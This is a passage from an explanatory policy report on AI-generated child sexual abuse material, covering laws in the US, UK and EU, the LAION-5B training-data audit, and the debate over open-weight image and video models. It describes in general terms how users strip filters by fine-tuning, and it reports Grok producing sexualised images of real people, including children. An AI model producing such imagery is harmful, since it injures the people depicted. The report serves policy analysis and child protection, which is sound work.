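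The ruling protects only possession at home, and the charges of production, distribution and transfer remain. Other courts still allow punishment for obtaining such images. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit in 2025 rejected a First Amendment challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children. Someone who has a generated image at home has usually either made it or received it, so prosecutors may still have a charge to bring. The odd result is that a person may have a right to keep an image but no right to make or obtain it. The Seventh Circuit did not have to decide whether making an image purely for oneself is also protected, a question that matters more now that people can generate images without a seller.

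The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It also leaves the 2003 "indistinguishable from" wording untested, because prosecutors charged Anderegg under the obscenity offence instead.

### Britain's offence for image generators

British prosecutors do not need to show that the child in an image exists. The law on indecent photographs also covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made, and a separate law covers certain non-photographic images. But the law on tools had a gap, because a person could legally possess or sell a model fine-tuned to produce CSAM, even though the images themselves would be illegal.

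In the UK, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service, so the offence can cover a complete model or a small add-on. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act also extends an existing ban on manuals for child abuse to guidance on making AI-generated CSAM.

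Because the offence covers models "made or adapted" for abuse, a general image model that can be misused is not automatically illegal. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". It targets people who optimise models for abuse, and it gives developers of general models no new duty to make them safer before release.

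The law also gives considerable protection to platforms that host models. A platform commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know the file was an abuse-image generator and removes it promptly on finding out. This is reasonable for a site with hundreds of thousands of uploads, but it gives the site little reason to look for such files. The offence will probably be more effective against individual sellers than at making platforms screen the models they host.

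None of this took effect when the Act became law on 29 April 2026. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) noted that only certain provisions began on 29 June. In late August, the official text of Part 5 still marked the image-generator offences as not in force anywhere in the UK. They start only when the responsible authorities set a date. Until then, the older bans on the images themselves apply.

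### The European Union's ban on systems

The European Union places more responsibility on developers than Britain does. In July 2026, a regulation amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a provider can fall under the EU ban if CSAM is the system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. The European Parliament's *AI Act* explains that providers may not put such systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards. The ban also covers people who use a system to make CSAM.

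So a British prosecutor has to consider what somebody made or adapted a model to do, while a European regulator can also consider what the model will predictably do. The European test gives developers a reason to add safeguards before anyone misuses their product. What counts as "adequate" is harder to define for an open-weight model, because users can remove many safeguards by fine-tuning. A regulator could judge the model as released or treat that fine-tuning as foreseeable.

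The EU is also updating its criminal law. On 22 June 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal on a new directive (*Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026). The IWF (2026) welcomed the directive because it would criminalise designing, adapting and supplying AI systems to make CSAM, much as the British Act does. The deal still needed formal adoption, and member states must write the directive into their own criminal law before prosecutors can use it.

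### Permission to test models

Laws against the images also hinder people trying to prevent them. Britain has made the clearest attempt to solve this. The factsheet describes a "Technology Testing Defence" in the new Act, which lets the government authorise selected organisations to possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing what the models can do. Its usefulness will depend on the detailed rules, because a realistic test also produces images, and the testers would need protection for making and storing them. The Act separately protects the police, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online safety regulator, when they handle generators as part of their work.

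Under the European ban, people have a defence if they did not act "without right" under national law. The existing directive on child sexual abuse gives medical and scientific purposes as examples of what countries may allow under that phrase. A laboratory's freedom to test could therefore vary between member states. American developers still have to test with harmless stand-ins.

To test well, testers with legal permission would also need secure storage, support for staff who see the images, and a way to tell developers what went wrong without passing on illegal material.

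### How much of this came from the 2023 report?

The report's influence is easiest to document within the institutions that produced it. Pfefferkorn cites the report repeatedly, adopts its term "CG-CSAM", and repeats its forecast that realistic generated images would lead to hundreds of thousands of reports. Because she worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory and thanked Thiel for his help, her paper shows how the Observatory brought the findings into legal debate, but it is weaker evidence that the report persuaded anyone outside those institutions.

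Thorn took the report's countermeasures to AI companies. In July 2023, a month after the report, it began a working group with All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit for people working on responsible technology. This led to the Safety by Design commitments of April 2024, which ten companies initially signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. They agreed to take measures when developing, releasing and maintaining their models, including cleaning training data, testing for misuse, marking output and hosting models responsibly.

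Much of that list matches the report's proposals, and Thorn contributed to both, which is good evidence that the report's ideas reached company policy. How far they changed what the companies do is harder to judge, because the published progress reports rely heavily on the companies' own assessments. An admission of unfinished work, such as Civitai's, is useful because outsiders can later check whether the work was done. But a list of completed measures would not show how often a company's models still produce abuse imagery, and the legal limits on testing make that figure very hard to obtain.

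Thorn also made a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In November 2024, NIST published AI 100-4, a guide to reducing the risks of synthetic content. It discusses filtering training data, blocking dangerous requests and outputs, hash matching and testing models for misuse. Thorn's submission may have influenced the guide, but the overlap with Thorn's recommendations alone does not prove this, since several of these methods were common well before 2023. The guide is only advice, and companies can ignore it without penalty.

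The report's link to legislation is weaker. The British government's factsheet cites IWF evidence in support of the new offence but does not cite the 2023 report. Some of that evidence is older than the report. In March 2023, the IWF had already found offenders sharing instructions for making AI-generated CSAM. British ministers therefore had a separate source of warnings and might well have acted without the Stanford and Thorn report.

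The European ban came later still. It was not in the European Commission's November 2025 proposal. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the member states' governments introduced it in March 2026, when they were concerned about "nudifier" apps as well as AI-generated CSAM. The Parliament was then pressing for a similar ban on intimate images made without consent. These concerns overlap with the report's subject, but the overlap does not show that the report led to the ban.

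## The dispute over openly released image models

Neither the British offence nor American federal law stops a company from publishing a capable general image model. Critics of open release see this as a serious gap. They argue that offenders have mainly used open-weight models, which run on private computers where no provider can see or refuse requests. Users can also remove the safeguards that developers add. The critics conclude that anyone who publishes a model's weights takes on a lasting responsibility for its misuse, because nobody can recall the copies.

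### Do offenders depend on open models?

There is good evidence that offenders favour open models. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reports that they prefer to start with Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022, and mostly use versions that hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography.

Stable Diffusion's popularity may partly explain why offenders use it. When Stability AI joined the IWF, the company said that the model powered 80% of all AI-generated imagery. If that is even roughly right, most offenders would use it even without a special reason. They also have a reason to prefer it, since a company that runs its own model is unlikely to let customers train it on abuse photographs.

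Some use of open models can be monitored, because many people use them through websites whose operators can inspect requests. One of these websites, Civitai, relied on OctoML for computing power. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML executives said their company was generating images that "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML then added a filter, which it could have done earlier.

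The claim about safeguards is mostly right. Stable Diffusion's first release came with a filter for explicit images, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off, as Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. Stronger protection may be possible. They cite a 2025 method for suppressing explicit content that withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on explicit images, while the model could still learn from harmless ones. Misuse would then take more computation, although a determined user could retrain for longer.

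### Abuse images in the training data

The case against the developers grew stronger in December 2023, when Thiel (2023) published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He examined LAION-5B, a dataset that the developers of Stable Diffusion drew on for training. LAION, a German nonprofit, had compiled about 5.8 billion web links to images, with captions. Anyone who trains a model on the dataset downloads the images from those links.

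Thiel explained his method to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. His team started with the entries that LAION's software had rated most likely to be explicit and sent their links to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching service, so the researchers never had to download the pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view child sexual abuse material, checked the matches.

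The dataset's makers had also used software that represents each image's content as a list of numbers. Thiel's team looked for entries whose numbers resembled those of the confirmed matches and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates to scan. Thorn's classifier flagged likely abuse images that were not in PhotoDNA's database, and the Canadian centre checked the highest-scoring ones. The team also compared exact fingerprints in the dataset with a list from NCMEC.

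The search produced 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. The confirmed figure is probably too low, partly because about 30% of the links that the team checked no longer worked. If the dead links had led to CSAM at the same rate as the live ones, the total would be about 43% higher. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found, but he called this a gut feeling.

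O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that researchers had previously thought these models could produce CSAM only by combining concepts. The study showed that the models could also have learned from abuse images directly. Thiel wrote that the CSAM probably had some influence on output, but not necessarily a drastic effect beyond what concept combination already allowed. He was also concerned that repeated copies of the same image could reinforce a model's depictions of particular victims.

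That caution seems right, because only about 1 entry in 1.8 million was suspect, and the training data for the first models also included ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography. Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model with and without the abuse images and comparing the CSAM each could generate, which almost nobody may lawfully do. The study is therefore better evidence of carelessness than of the images' effect on what the models could generate. A check against existing hash lists would have caught many of these images before anyone trained a model on them.

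### How LAION and Stability AI responded

LAION (2023) withdrew the dataset on 19 December, the day before Stanford published the study, and defended its filters as "rigorous". Thiel thought the filters had removed some material, but that LAION could have removed every known image if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. 404 Media found public chats from as far back as 2021 in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of CSAM in their datasets.

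LAION complained that it first heard of the findings from Bloomberg, one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The criticism is fair, because security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first, and with a warning LAION could have withdrawn the dataset sooner.

LAION (2024) released a cleaned version of the dataset the following August. It had compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian centre, as well as Thiel's list, and removed 2,236 links. Thiel had worried that anyone could find the illegal links by comparing a cleaned dataset with the old one. LAION avoided this by also deleting tens of millions of other entries.

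LAION called 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to CSAM known to its partners, since many of those links were probably dead. The figure is not a strict upper bound, because LAION used exact hashes, which miss an image that someone has resized or saved again. A link that was dead in 2024 may also have worked when developers downloaded their training data in 2022. One of the two cleaned versions keeps much of the adult content. LAION describes no general removal of ordinary pictures of children. It describes removing only links that matched 399 reported by Human Rights Watch because they might expose children's private information. A developer who used that version would still have both kinds of images needed for concept combination.

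Stability AI said it had filtered LAION's data before training and that it blocked unsafe requests on its own platform, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). It told O'Brien and Hadero that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion and had not released the older version that Thiel singled out. These statements may be accurate for the company's later models, but Thiel said the first models were trained on a broad sample of LAION-5B that included most of the CSAM he found. Filters on a company's website also do not affect copies on private computers.

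### Can anyone take back Stable Diffusion 1.5?

The older version was Stable Diffusion 1.5, and responsibility for it is hard to assign. According to Thorn, the New York company Runway ML released it, building on joint work with a research group in Munich. Stability AI provided computing power, and both Stability AI and Hugging Face funded the dataset.

Thiel's study urged platforms to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safeguards. The original model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, days after the Berkeley researcher David Evan Harris asked why it was still available. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thorn found no similar action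 on other sites that hosted the model, including GitHub and Civitai.

By then, removal could do little to stop committed offenders. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre had told O'Brien and Hadero that many people had the model on their own machines, so "we can't take that back." Thiel estimated that there were thousands of derived models, which still work without the original.

Users can also restore what a site deletes. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, Civitai banned models that recreate real people. Users soon archived more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

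Kamachee and colleagues still think removal is worthwhile. They cite research finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison works well for teenagers who make nude images of classmates, since many will give up if the tools are hard to find. It works less well for members of abuse forums, who already have the tools and can share them.

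The evidence is better on whether a developer's choices before release matter. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues found 186 models on Civitai for explicit content that were based on version 2, compared with 37,075 based on version 1.

That comparison exaggerates the filter's direct effect. The reported ratios imply that version 2 had only about 930 non-explicit models, compared with about 76,000 for version 1, so users avoided version 2 for almost everything. Version 2 had 20 explicit models for every 100 non-explicit ones, and version 1 had 49, which is a much smaller difference. Some users did abandon version 2 because it could not produce explicit images, so the filter may also explain part of its general unpopularity. But they could abandon it because they still had version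 1. Without it, more of them might have fine-tuned version 2 to restore what the filter had removed.

The first release weakened the protection in the next one, which supports the critics' claim about lasting responsibility. Developers also knew of other options in 2022. OpenAI kept its image generator DALL-E 2 on its own servers, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it at scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Google decided against releasing its Imagen model after an audit of a LAION dataset found pornography and other inappropriate content.

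However, the original developers share that responsibility with the people who altered their models. Thorn thinks that even if the makers of version 1.5 had cleaned their data carefully, the effect would have been limited unless hobbyists had taken the same care.

### How much risk does openness add?

Defenders of open models ask how much marginal risk a release creates, meaning risk beyond what closed models and older tools already pose. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that open models can spread power more widely and support innovation, competition and transparency. They also propose a method for assessing marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. Applied to AI-generated CSAM, the method gives roughly this result.

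| Step | Result for AI-generated CSAM |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Offenders generate realistic images privately, including images of known victims |
| Assess the risk without open models | Abuse photographs already circulated, but realistic fakes took skill and time |
| Assess existing defences | Hash matching works for known images and misses new ones |
| Show the added risk | Anyone with a home computer can make realistic images quickly and in bulk |
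| Assess how hard it is to defend against | Very hard, since developers cannot monitor or recall copies |
| State the uncertainties | Nobody knows the total volume, or what offenders would do without open models |

Few other feared misuses had such clear evidence when Kapoor and colleagues wrote. They reviewed seven types and found that most past studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk. But Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from the university's AI institute, listed AI-generated CSAM among the better-documented harms of open models. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, an essay accompanying the brief, made the same exception while calling the evidence for biological and cybersecurity risks overstated. (That was in 2023, and models have become far more capable since.)

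Defenders of openness can consistently accept the harm from AI-generated child sexual abuse material as proven, because they ask for evidence of added harm and investigators have found the images, the victims and the models. Accepting that evidence for image generators does not require anyone to support restricting open language models, which raise different dangers.

When Thorn updated its 2023 study, photorealistic AI-generated images still made up only about 1% of the CSAM files in the communities it sampled. But the photorealistic share of the AI-generated images had risen from 66% to 82.8%.

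The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached a similar position in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. But it also concluded that open models add to the risk of AI-generated CSAM, compared with both closed models and older technology, because they let people produce so much of it so quickly.

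These conclusions are compatible because NTIA's mandate covered much larger models. Under a 2023 executive order, NTIA was studying models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and it used 10 billion as its cut-off. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million, so a restriction using that threshold would not have covered it. NTIA also counted a risk as marginal only if the large models made it worse than smaller models did. On a strict reading, its example fails that test because smaller models were already causing the harm. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from those smaller models.

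People on both sides of the dispute agree that a model's size is a poor guide for regulators. Stanford HAI called licensing based on computing power "mismatched" to this harm, since image models need far less of it to train. Thiel similarly told Hendrix that regulators should look at what a model can do.

NTIA also asked what a future release would add to the models people already have. For still images, the best argument against new restrictions is probably that another model like Stable Diffusion 1.5 would give offenders little they lack. That argument is much weaker for a model with a new ability, such as generating realistic video.

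### Open video models

Kamachee and colleagues studied ten popular families of open-weight video models in late 2025, searching for each on Civitai and an archive of its models. One family accounted for 62% of the hits for explicit models and 41% of the hits for other models. It also accounted for 94% of the explicit videos on Civitai and 91% of the other videos, so its general popularity explains much of its dominance. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that the same family accounted for 66.5% of the videos in an online community that shares sexual imagery made without consent.

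Neither study measured CSAM. Kamachee and colleagues used explicit content as a proxy for abusive content, which is a large assumption. But the IWF recorded a jump in AI-generated abuse videos in the year that open video models spread, which makes it plausible that video models are following the same course as image models.

Although the developers of these models had three years of warning, only one of the ten technical reports mentions, in a single sentence, filtering explicit content from training data. Only one describes tests for sexual content, and none mentions testing the model after harmful fine-tuning. Some developers may have done more than they published, but only one replied when Kamachee and colleagues contacted all ten.

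### Abuse through closed services

The best evidence against treating openness as the main problem comes from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its image generator runs on xAI's servers, and the company deliberately allowed explicit content. When Kamachee and colleagues collected their data in November 2025, Grok was less associated with explicit content, relative to its other uses, than the leading open video models. In late December, people began using its image-editing feature to sexualise photographs of real people. At the peak, Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour.

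That figure does not separate children from adults, and a sexualised image may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Kamachee and colleagues cite, reported sexualised images of children as well as women. The IWF has also found AI-generated abuse images on chatbot services on the ordinary web, and says some companies have launched generative tools without adequate safeguards.

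A company that keeps its model closed can refuse requests, but it may choose not to, and it can change that decision later. X restricted some of Grok's image generation in January 2026 after a public backlash, according to news reports listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), although one report cited by Kamachee and colleagues said that Grok would still make sexual deepfakes. A developer cannot make even a partial correction like this to copies of an open model that others have downloaded. Poor safeguards can lead to harm with either kind of model, but the harm is much harder to stop when the weights are public.

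### Four different remedies

Arguments about open models often run together four policies that affect different people.

Restricting release affects developers and works only for models that nobody has published yet. It also burdens legitimate users and researchers the most. Thiel, whose work gave critics much of their evidence, told Hendrix that he did not oppose open models and preferred transparency to strict rules on distribution. A milder option is a staged release, in which a company first runs the model on its own servers, watches how people misuse it and fixes what it can before publishing the weights.

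Cleaning training data is compatible with openness and may depend on it. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was public, and he wanted closed companies to open their datasets to audits too. Creţu and colleagues found that fine-tuning largely cancels the benefit of cleaning for open models, so cleaning would help most with closed ones.

Rules for hosting platforms can cover the altered models that offenders prefer, which the original developers do not control. But the rules would mostly deter casual users, and they may become less useful as video models improve. Some video models can animate a single photograph of a person, so a ban on add-ons that depict particular people would not affect them.

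Punishing users works whichever model they chose, and it is the only one of the four approaches that applies to someone who already has a copy of the model. But the police have to find that person first, usually after the harm has occurred, and private use leaves little evidence.

None of these policies clearly covers a company that runs a closed model with weak safeguards. An Arkansas law from April 2025 comes closer by letting the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator that someone used to make deepfakes, if the company lacked "reasonable safeguards". The law applies whether or not the weights are public, but courts would have to decide what is reasonable for a model whose safeguards any user can remove.
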